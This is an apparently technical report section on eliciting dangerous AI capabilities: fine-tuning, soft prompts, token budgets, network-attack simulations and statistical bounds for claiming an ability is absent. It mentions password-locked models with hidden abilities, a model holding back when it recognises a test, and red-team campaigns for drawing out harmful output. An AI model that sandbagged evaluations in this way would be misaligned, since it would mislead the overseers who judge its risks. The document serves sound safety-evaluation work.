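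When a model fails even after fine-tuning, the evaluator should check how well it learned the examples. If it reproduces them but fails on new problems, the examples may have been too few or too narrow. If it cannot reproduce good examples, the ability is more likely to be missing, although the training settings may also have been wrong. The model might still succeed with tools it did not have in the test, so the evaluator should also test the fine-tuned copy in the best available scaffold.

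### Prompts optimised by gradient

When a model succeeds after fine-tuning, evaluators can't tell from that alone whether the training uncovered the ability or taught it. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A soft prompt is a set of extra embeddings that need not correspond to any real word. The evaluator inserts these embeddings into the input. As in training, software then measures the error in the model's output, calculates how a small change to each number in the soft prompt would reduce the error, adjusts the numbers, and repeats the process many times.

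Nordby uses the length of the soft prompt to measure how far the model is from a behaviour. If L(n) is the model's error after optimising a soft prompt of n tokens, and T is the highest acceptable error, then

distance = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T

A behaviour that needs one token is easy to bring out, and one that needs many is further away. If there is no natural threshold, the evaluator can look for saturation, the point where another token hardly helps:

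saturation = the smallest n for which L(n) − L(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the smallest improvement worth counting. (The paper prints the two errors in the opposite order, which would count any improvement as saturation.)

Nordby tried soft prompts on small language models with 70 million to 410 million weights. A soft prompt of four tokens got even the smallest model to repeat a single token over and over, cutting its error from 19.1 to 0.0004. Soft prompts did not improve the models' prediction of ordinary text from their training data. Nordby had expected this, because training had already optimised the models for that task.

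Failing to draw out an ability with soft prompts is evidence about a much wider range of inputs than failing with handwritten prompts, but only if the optimisation worked. A one-token soft prompt slightly raised the 410-million-weight model's error on ordinary text, from 2.64 to 2.66. Nordby suggests that noisy or incomplete training may be the reason. If the optimisation misses a prompt that would do no harm, it may also miss one that brings out a hidden ability.

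Fine-tuning is at least as strong as soft prompting because it can change far more of the model, but success with a soft prompt is better evidence about the original weights. That evidence is not conclusive, because a long soft prompt contains thousands of adjustable numbers and may carry information about the task. As with latent interventions, a success does not show that a customer could get the same effect. Nordby's largest models were tiny by current standards.

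### Faults in the software that runs the model

Many evaluators test a model through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers, and a fault at the provider can look like a lack of ability. Epoch AI tested several openly available models through different providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and found that every model's score depended on the provider. Some providers rejected requests because there were too many. Others returned empty answers or cut answers off below the advertised length. One provider never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so the model scored the same at all three levels of that setting.

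Providers were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, a newer model, than established ones such as Qwen3. Epoch AI says this matches other releases, in which providers fix early bugs over time but evaluators want to test as soon as possible. This is a reason to repeat an early test even though the weights have not changed. The evidence is limited because Epoch AI compared different models at one time instead of following one model for months after release. It also counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it normally avoids when publishing scores.

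Faults can also hide the benefit of better elicitation. In Starace's experiment, a software defect crashed many runs in the two structured scaffolds, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only about 80% of its runs with them on the harder questions. The gap between its best and worst scaffolds was 14 points when crashes counted as failures and 28 points when the runs affected by the defect were excluded. If crashes were more common on difficult questions, excluding those runs exaggerates the gap, so the true figure may lie between the two.

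Evaluators usually detect such faults by reproducing a known score. The Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4 to validate its set-up. A dangerous skill may have no published score, but the evaluator can run a public benchmark through the same provider. A score clearly below the published one suggests a fault. Small differences may be due to chance. At a score of 77% on 198 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so two runs can easily differ by 4 points or more.

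Evaluators can run other checks without a known score to compare against. They can count crashes and cut-off answers separately from wrong ones, and confirm that changing the reasoning setting changes the length of the answers. They can also send the same questions to the developer's own service, although Epoch AI warns that such services often have weaker data security, which matters if the questions are secret. If evaluators find a fault, switching providers or repairing the software is better than waiting a fixed number of weeks.

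### Sorting failures by how easily they can be fixed

AISI has given its teams a shared checklist to make elicitation less dependent on individual skill. The checklist includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot study and keeping the questions used to improve a prompt separate from those used for the final score. Researchers also find and fix glaring failures, and they report techniques that did not work so that colleagues do not repeat them. AISI also considers who might misuse the model. A lone novice may have only a simple prompt, while a well-funded group could build a scaffold with several models working together, so a failure with the simple prompt is little evidence that the scaffold would fail too.

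METR (2024) published guidelines that start from the reasons for failure. Evaluators read the record of each failed run and put the failure into one of these groups:

- Spurious failures have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the scaffold cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea.
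- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may run out of its token budget, but one that checks less may make more mistakes.

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should correct every spurious failure, even in the final test. They can repair the cause and rerun the task, correct the run by hand, or count it as a success. They should try to fix real failures on practice tasks but leave them uncorrected in the final test. METR called these guidelines informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures divide neatly into spurious and real ones.

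In METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the evaluators estimated that about half of the failures they examined could plausibly be fixed in ways that would work across tasks. In a small experiment, they took ten failed attempts in which the model had jumped to an unsupported conclusion and removed this kind of mistake by hand. Four of the ten then succeeded. Some might also have succeeded on an ordinary second try, and a person chose what to correct, so the result is better evidence that the model could improve than of how much it could improve.

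An evaluator who runs out of time can report a low score without claiming that it is the model's limit. After testing OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, METR reported that neither outperformed the best public model it had evaluated, but that it could not confidently set an upper bound on their capabilities.

### When to stop improving the test

METR's guidelines let evaluators stop working on the practice tasks once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and all the major types of other failure. They can also stop after addressing the five main causes of failure, even if new types keep appearing. They then run the final test on tasks they have not used for practice.

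An evaluator can add a numerical stopping rule similar to Nordby's saturation point. For example, work could stop when three successive changes of different kinds, such as a new tool, a new scaffold and fine-tuning, each raise the practice score by less than 5 points. The threshold has to suit the size of the test. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks and a score near 20%, the difference between two separate runs has a standard error of almost 6 points, so chance could easily hide a gain of 5. More tasks or repeated attempts reduce this error.

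Evaluators have to try different kinds of changes because one method can stop helping while another would still work. More attempts at the original prompt could not have raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests much above 0.5, but it reached 1.00 with tools. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment, adding more of Llama 7B's answers stopped helping, though better examples would have revealed more.

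Some improvements also work only in combination. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached only 0.26 with tools but without a clearer explanation of the task, and the explanation might have done little without the tools. Evaluators who test each change alone and discard those that fail could miss a combination that works.

A series of small gains does not rule out a large one later. In Nordby's test, a model with 410 million weights had to repeat a string of five tokens. Its error was 2.24 with a soft prompt of one token, 1.56 with four, 1.40 with 16 and 0.02 with 64. An evaluator might have stopped at 16 tokens, because quadrupling the length from four had reduced the error by only 0.16.

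When every score is zero, the evaluator should apply the stopping rule to partial credit or to scores on easier versions of the task. These may improve before scores on the full task do, as they can during training. METR treats a low success rate on relatively easy tasks as a warning that the elicitation may be inadequate.

METR suggests two ways to check whether evaluators stop too early. The first is to run the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which has a known hidden ability. If the team stops before finding that ability, its stopping rule is too lax for abilities of that kind. The second is to ask a different team to beat the final score. If the second team succeeds by a wide margin, the first team stopped too early.

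## Test runs that end before the system has finished

Suppose a model needs 40 million tokens to break into a simulated network, but the evaluator's software stops every run at 10 million. Every run will fail, no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the test under that limit. The failures show only that the model did not succeed within 10 million tokens.

Statisticians call such an observation censored. If a medical study ends after five years, the researchers know only that a surviving patient lived at least that long. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) describes AI agents in the same terms. If T is the amount of work an agent needs to complete a task and C is the budget, the evaluator observes only

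min(T, C)

When a run reaches its budget limit without success, the evaluator learns only that this budget was not enough. The model could have succeeded with 1% more, or it might never succeed however long it ran. If the model instead submits a wrong answer and stops before the limit, a larger budget would not have changed the result. Evaluators therefore need to record why each run ended as well as whether it succeeded.

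*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a case where the token budget accounted for most of the failures. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, the agent completed 1 of 48 runs on a set of construction tasks, often using up the budget before writing anything. With 230,000 tokens, it completed 32 of 62. In a small control test, the instructions still gave the limit as 115,000 tokens, but the software allowed 230,000. The agent succeeded in all four runs, compared with one of eight earlier runs on the same two tasks. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the extra tokens rather than from the limit stated in the instructions.

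### Twelve models with larger budgets

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI reported how much scores on well-known benchmarks change with larger budgets. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also reused data from two AISI security tests: a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which ten models had attempted, and The Last Ones, which five had attempted. The study covered 12 models in all, with five runs per task. On the five main benchmarks, each model made five runs with feedback on its answers and five without.

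A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a run of millions of tokens needs a way to discard old material. When the text passed 130,000 tokens, the software had the model summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and after each one the software prompted it to refine the answer or try something substantially different. When the model received feedback, the run ended at the first fully correct answer. With or without feedback, the software also ended a run if a second model judged at least three successive answers equivalent.

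On most of the benchmarks, a run counted as a success from its first correct answer, so

score at budget t = (runs with a correct answer within t tokens) / (all runs)

One long run therefore also gives a result for every smaller budget. The score can't fall as t grows, even if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. This somewhat overstates the models' performance in the runs without feedback, because a user would not know which answer to keep. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in those runs, scores fell on most benchmarks.

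The gains beyond typical published budgets, averaged over the six models, were as follows:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
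| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems.

All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes earlier work with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

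### Why the public summary gives larger gains

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the public summary of this research, gives a different impression of the software tests, reporting that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%.

Most of the difference between the two accounts comes from where they start measuring gains. Published TerminalBench tests limit each task to between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, and published SWE-Bench Pro tests allow between 50 and 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert these limits into tokens, getting about 0.9 to 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. They then measured the gain from the top of each range. The two accounts are compatible if scores rise quickly over the first several million tokens and then level off. In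 that case, an evaluator who uses the shortest published limits would miss most of that increase.

The units probably differ as well. The summary gives a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam for budgets up to 5 million tokens, while the paper gives 11.9 points from a much lower starting budget. The score cannot fall as the budget grows, so the average gain from 1 million tokens cannot exceed the gain from 64,000. The summary's percentages are therefore probably relative increases (a rise from 40% to 50% counts as 25%), unless they cover a different selection of models.

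Readers often cannot correct other published scores in this way. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources for scores on these benchmarks, and 42 did not state a token limit.

### Testing for a plateau

To judge whether a score is still rising when the budget runs out, McFadyen and colleagues calculate

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 62% at 50 million, growth is 2 / log₁₀(2), or about 6.6 points. The study counts a curve as having reached a plateau when growth is below 1 point, so this model's curve is far from a plateau. If it kept gaining 2 points per doubling, the model would score about 69% at 500 million tokens.

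On small tests, one success can decide the result. The 71 capture-the-flag tasks have five runs each, or 355 in total, so one extra success in the second half of the budget gives growth of 0.9 points, and two give 1.9. FrontierMath has only 60 runs per model in each feedback condition, so one late success gives growth of 5.5 points. A plateau on FrontierMath therefore means that none of the 60 runs first succeeded in the second half of its budget, which could easily happen by chance if late successes are rare.

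The formula can also mislead when every score is zero, and the attack simulation The Last Ones is an example. The model has to explore a network of several machines, exploit weaknesses, steal login details, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar programs work. The final goal is to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI groups the simulation's 32 steps into nine milestones. A well-defended network would be harder to attack, because the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

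No model that AISI tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. If evaluators had set the limit at 20 million, they would have recorded no complete attacks at either 10 million or 20 million. Growth at the cap would have been zero, which meets the formula's definition of a plateau, even for a model that could finish with a larger budget. The number of steps completed is more informative. By that measure, three of the five models in the study were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newest, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

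### Why newer models gain more

Until recently, raising the token limit seldom changed the result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that most of the models tested reached a plateau far below their token limits. According to AISI, older models lost track of what they had done, recovered poorly from mistakes and planned badly over long tasks, so extra tokens mostly prolonged runs that had already gone wrong.

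A model that can stay on track during a long task benefits more from a large token budget. McFadyen and colleagues separated this effect from efficiency by comparing models on individual tasks. On all six benchmarks analysed, newer models solved more tasks in at least two runs. On every benchmark except HealthBench, they also succeeded more consistently at the tasks they could solve. They used significantly fewer tokens per solution on four of the six. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, also reports that newer models can make use of more tokens.

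A low token budget can hide progress between model generations. AISI estimates the length of security task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. For one recent model, this was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 4 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend in this measure was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

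### When the test itself causes the plateau

A curve can flatten because runs end for reasons other than the budget. On HealthBench, every run without feedback ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers. The same was true of 94% of such runs on FrontierMath and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro. The 10-million-token budget on HealthBench therefore shows little about what a model would do with 10 million tokens of productive work. McFadyen and colleagues leave open the possibilities that the models lacked the medical knowledge to improve their answers or that a different prompt would have kept them working.

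Telling the model when an answer is wrong can also affect the result. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 points with feedback and 9 points without. Five of the six models reached a plateau before 5 million tokens without feedback, while some, including Claude Opus 4, were still improving with it. Feedback had a smaller but significant effect on SWE-Bench Pro and no significant effect on the other three main benchmarks. An evaluator should include feedback if the intended user would have it, as someone testing an attack program would.

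A model can use up its token budget without getting any closer to a solution, so a run that hits the limit would not necessarily have succeeded with more tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model hit the token limit in about 81% of its failed runs on Cybench, a set of security tasks, yet substantially larger budgets hardly improved its success rate. The exercise covered budgets of about 5 million tokens, so it doesn't rule out successes at 50 million.

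### One long run or several short ones

With 10 million tokens to spend on a task, an evaluator can make one run of 10 million or ten of 1 million. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by working out what their runs would have achieved with smaller limits. The second and third columns show how often at least one run succeeded when the total equalled the study's budget for that benchmark:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
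|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

Short runs did much better than one long run on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where a model loses little by starting over. On the other benchmarks, where the model has to build something up inside a computer environment, ten short runs did worse than one long run until the total budget was large. Newer models generally benefited less from splitting the budget, and three of the newest did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

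*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains that short runs are a poor substitute for long ones because the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies relatively little between successful runs. If a task usually takes around 20 million tokens, fifty runs of 1 million will probably all fail, while one run of 50 million has a good chance of succeeding. The statistical methods in the next section, which estimate a success rate from repeated failures, therefore apply only to the token budget the evaluator used.

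Very long runs also have a weakness. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks without a single right answer, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program run faster. They gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems and tracked the best solution so far. Because the problems were scored differently, they compared results using Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

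Independent short attempts provide a natural baseline. Suppose one agent makes n attempts and an identical agent makes m. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first agent has it are n to m. Its advantage is

400 × log₁₀(n / m) Elo points

so ten times as many attempts are worth 400 points. Some agents at first gained more than this from a tenfold increase in tokens within one run, because they could build on their earlier work. By the largest budgets, all four gained less, averaged over the problems. From that point, starting afresh was a better use of tokens than continuing.

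Liu and colleagues used the crossover to divide 100 million tokens on a packing problem. Three parallel runs beat one long run by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short runs by 355 points, equivalent to winning about 89%. The best number of runs will differ for other tasks and agents. For a task with a definite end, such as a network attack, each run must first be long enough to finish.

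### Choosing a budget

The time a person would need is a rough guide to how long a run must be. AISI took the fewest tokens that any agent had needed for each of 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks, and found that

tokens ≈ a × (human time)^b

where a is a constant and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling the human time therefore multiplies the tokens by between 1.6 and 2. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, even if the model is working at a normal pace. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes the related point that a longer task takes more work whoever does it, so a larger token bill need not mean that the model is less efficient.

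The formula is too uncertain to set an exact budget. AISI also gives examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These rise much faster than the formula allows, since a 40-hour week should take at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour. The data also leaves out tasks that no agent solved, some of which may have needed more tokens than the tests permitted. Human time estimates are also of little help for tasks of similar length. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared expert ratings with token use on 500 software tasks and found only a modest correlation. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

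Evaluators can check their first estimate by running a few tasks well beyond it. Irregular suggests comparing budgets by

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

In the power electronics experiment, if every run had used its full allowance, doubling the token limit would have reduced the output tokens used per success from about 5.5 million to about 450,000, a factor of roughly 12. At some point, raising the limit increases the tokens used per success, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already failed. The minimum shows how few tokens someone could use per success, but the limit that achieves it may be too low for the hardest tasks, and the minimum is undefined if no run succeeds.

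To rule out a dangerous ability, the evaluator should base the token limit on what an attacker could spend. Runs of up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Even a small criminal group could afford hundreds of them, so a system's failure within 2.5 million tokens is weak evidence that such a group couldn't succeed with it.

Shorter runs are still useful for deciding which models to test fully. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart using 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation allowed up to 27 billion tokens in total. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which is usually what evaluators need to know about a dangerous ability.

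### When a flat curve supports a negative claim

If the failed runs used the extra tokens and made no progress, a flat curve is good evidence that more tokens would not help. Suppose that in every run a model completes six steps of The Last Ones by 20 million tokens and is still at six after 100 million. Suppose also that the records show it trying new approaches throughout, and that no time limit or software fault interrupted it. The evaluator could then reasonably report that this model, with this scaffold, is unlikely to complete the attack within 100 million tokens. If the model had stopped at 25 million because it kept submitting the same answer, the evaluator would have to change the prompt or scaffold and rerun the test before making that claim.

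Evaluators should also look at each task separately, because an average over 100 tasks can stay almost flat even when a model solves one dangerous task for the first time near the limit. If the score levels off in long runs, evaluators can test whether it rises when they split the budget across a few parallel runs or give the model feedback on its mistakes.

The report should give the budget in tokens as well as money. If the price per token falls, a finding that nobody could get a model to succeed for $1,000 may no longer hold, but a finding that the model fails within 100 million tokens is unaffected.

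## How many failed attempts support a claim of absence

Even with a large token budget, a model that succeeds only occasionally can fail every run of a test by chance. An evaluator can't conclude from failures alone that the success rate is zero, but can calculate the highest rate reasonably compatible with them.

### The upper bound after a run of failures

Suppose a model has the same chance p of success on every attempt, and no attempt affects another. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator chooses how improbable a run of failures must be before rejecting a value of p, usually 5%, and solves

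(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true success rate were higher than this bound, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for a small success rate p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Rule of three |
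|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 0.1% |

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same figure of 2,995 for false alarms in software that detects AI-written text. It warns that the bound is not a probability about the rate itself. 299 failures alone don't establish a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test.

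The same formula shows how often a small test misses a real ability. If a model succeeds in 3% of attempts, a test of five attempts will produce only failures 86% of the time. That falls to 40% with 30 attempts and 5% with 100. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes audits for AI research agents, gives a similar warning about its standard of 96 runs. If an agent finds a certain route to a result in 1% of runs, 96 runs will miss it 38% of the time. The paper also uses a stricter error level of 1%, which raises the number of failures needed for a 1% bound on the success rate from 299 to 459.

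If Claude Mythos Preview had failed all ten of its attempts at The Last Ones, a success rate of up to 26% would still have been possible. Ten attempts are also too few for most comparisons between models. Shah reports that the newer Mythos checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the earlier one. If the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would have at least six of those successes about 18% of the time.

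Comparing two rare success rates takes far more attempts than bounding one. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an evaluator needs about 3,700 attempts with each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 1% to 0.5%.

Testing for several abilities also raises the number of failures needed. If ten claims each carry a 5% risk of error, the chance that at least one is wrong can be much higher than 5%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) divides the permitted error equally among the claims. With ten claims, each is allowed a 0.5% risk, so a bound of 1% takes 528 failures per ability instead of 299.

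### Attempts that are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. If an evaluator makes five attempts at each of 20 tasks, for 100 in total, the later attempts at each task add less information than the first about how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

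effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. The result of one attempt does not help predict the next if ρ is 0, and all the attempts at a task have the same result if ρ is 1. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 100 attempts count as about 33 independent attempts. Using 33 instead of 100 in the formula raises the upper bound from 3.0% to 8.7%.

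The 8.7% is only a rough figure. Kaur warns against using the effective number in the exact formula, which is meant for whole numbers of independent attempts, and recommends modelling the correlation directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives each task its own success rate. With the same correlation, the chance that a task's five attempts all fail is

(1 − p) × (1 − p/2) × (1 − p/3) × (1 − p/4) × (1 − p/5)

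where p is the average success rate over all such tasks. Setting the twentieth power of this product equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 6.4%. Both methods agree that the bound should be well above 3.0%.

An evaluator who sees only failures cannot estimate ρ from them, because the results don't vary. The estimate has to come from other data, such as results on easier tasks or a stronger model's results on the same tasks. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1, so that the 20 tasks count as 20 attempts and the bound is 14%.

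Reports sometimes mix counts of prompts with counts of responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The share of prompts is 1.2%, but a reader cannot work out the share of responses, which is closer to what users would experience.

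Trials are even easier to miscount when a person does the testing. If an expert tries 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because they all depend on one person's approach. A second trial would need a fresh start, for example with a different expert who has not seen the first one's results.

### What to repeat

An evaluator should choose what to repeat based on the claim. If the question is whether the model can break into one particular network, the evaluator should run it repeatedly on that network. Fresh runs are independent of one another because the weights and the set-up are fixed, so 299 failures support an upper bound of 1% on the model's success rate for that network, but they provide almost no evidence about other networks.

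New tasks are more useful than more runs at the old ones when the claim is about a kind of task. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, 100 attempts count as 100 independent attempts when each is at a different task, but as only about 33 when spread evenly over 20 tasks and 18 when spread over ten. Good tasks are expensive to build, though, and some repetition still helps to find abilities that work only occasionally. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) recommends recording results with responses grouped by question and questions grouped by task, so that a statistical model can separate the sources of variation.

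Repeating a test with different prompts and scaffolds supports a claim about a range of conditions, but pooling the results can hide a prompt that works much better than the others. If a model fails ten times with each of ten prompts, the 100 failures give an upper bound of 3% on its average success rate over these prompts. But each prompt has only ten failures, so the success rate for any single prompt could be as high as 26%. An attacker would use the best prompt, so it is better to look for the strongest prompt and scaffold on practice tasks, and then spend most of the final attempts on those.

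Repeating training from a different random starting point helps only with claims about training. A released model has one set of weights, and the abilities of a model trained from another starting point are weak evidence about its own. But a developer who wants to predict the next training run needs to try several starting points, because some of Park and colleagues' image generators learned to respond to ordinary prompts and others never did. Fine-tuning used for elicitation also needs repeated runs. If five runs all fail, the chance that a sixth would succeed could still be as high as 45%.

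### Likelihood ratios

The upper bound describes success under the conditions of the test. It doesn't take into account how good the test is at bringing out the ability in a model that has it. A likelihood ratio does, by comparing how probable the result would be in each case:

likelihood ratio = (chance of this result if the model has the ability) / (chance of this result if it does not)

The evaluator multiplies the odds before the test that the model has the ability by this ratio to get the odds afterwards. If the odds were even and the ratio is 1/10, they fall to 1 to 10.

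For n independent failures, the ratio is

((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))^n

where q₁ is the chance that the test produces a success from a model with the ability, and q₀ is the chance that it does so from a model without it. Suppose q₀ is zero and a test with a plain prompt has a q₁ of 2%, while a test with good tools has a q₁ of 71%. These are close to GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the memory-error tests before and after Glazunov and Brand added tools. A single failure with the tools then gives a ratio of 0.29. It would take about 61 failures with the plain prompt to get the same ratio.

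Kaur applies this formula to red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. The two hypotheses are that the model's risk is elevated and that it is acceptable. If a skilled campaign would succeed against 90% of high-risk models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds of elevated versus acceptable risk by nine. Kaur compares this with a fixed set of prompts that each draw harmful output 0.1% of the time from a high-risk model and 0.05% of the time from an acceptable one. About 4,400 such prompts would have to fail to provide as much evidence.

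A high success rate does not by itself make a test informative. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of high-risk models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns multiply the odds that the model is acceptable by only 7.6, less than one failure of the better campaign would. Kaur concludes that how well a procedure distinguishes between the hypotheses matters more than its number of trials. The percentages are illustrations, not measurements of real procedures.

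Kaur wrote the paper at APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security company that might benefit from a finding that skilled attacks are better than standard benchmarks. Readers don't have to trust the company, though, because they can check the algebra themselves. The formulas and worked figures are correct, but one table caption is wrong. It puts the difference in evidence between one campaign of the better kind and five of the worse kind at two orders of magnitude, but the values in the table are 3.17 and 2.92 bits, and each bit is a factor of two.

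The abstract says that when harmful outputs are common enough, a test with none is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure, but this comparison is between two rates. With 520 prompts and a choice between rates of 1% and 0.5%, one harmful output is fewer than either rate predicts, so it also favours the lower rate, as Kaur explains in the body of the paper. If the question is whether the model can produce the output at all, one genuine success shows that it can.

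To use the formula, an evaluator needs estimates of q₁ and q₀. For q₁, Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same test on a model known to have the ability. Password-locked models can serve as this control. The estimate will be too high if the model under test recognises the test and holds back while the control does not. For q₀, the evaluator could use a model known to lack the ability, or a task that is impossible to solve as intended.

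How small the ratio has to be depends on the cost of a mistake. Kaur derives

required ratio = 1 / (L × prior odds)

where L is the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one needlessly. With even odds and L = 100, the required ratio is 1/100. If a set of fixed prompts has to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, this takes 915 clean results. For 0.1% against 0.05% it takes 9,204, and for 0.01% against 0.005% it takes 92,097. For very rare harms, collecting more prompts of the same kind soon becomes impractical, and a more discriminating test is the only realistic way to get enough evidence.

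### Stopping a test early

An evaluator can sometimes use a sequential test instead of fixing the number of attempts in advance. The evaluator checks the evidence after each attempt and stops when it is strong enough. The classic version is the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratio.

Suppose an evaluator wants to decide whether a system's success rate is 0.5%, which would be tolerable, or 5%, which would not, with at most about a 5% chance of error either way. The total starts at zero.

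- Each failure adds ln(0.995 / 0.95), or 0.0463.
- Each success subtracts ln(0.05 / 0.005), or 2.303.
- At +2.944, which is ln(0.95 / 0.05), the evaluator stops in favour of 0.5%.
- At −2.944, the evaluator stops in favour of 5%.

Sixty-three failures in a row bring the total to 2.916, and the sixty-fourth takes it past the limit. One success cancels about 50 failures, so a model that succeeds once early needs 114 failures in all to reach the limit. Two successes within the first 37 attempts end the test in favour of the 5% success rate.

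A test with a fixed number of attempts and the same two error limits would need 124 attempts and allow up to two successes. The sequential test takes 64 attempts if the model never succeeds, and a little over 80 on average if its true success rate is 0.5%. This is in line with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. According to its abstract, such a test needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the ability is absent. The saving depends on the two rates and the permitted errors, so evaluators should calculate it for their own case.

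Passing the test shows only that a success rate of 0.5% fits the results much better than 5% does. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would still fail 64 times in a row in 27% of tests. If a rate of 2% would be dangerous, the test should have used 2% as its upper rate, which would take more attempts.

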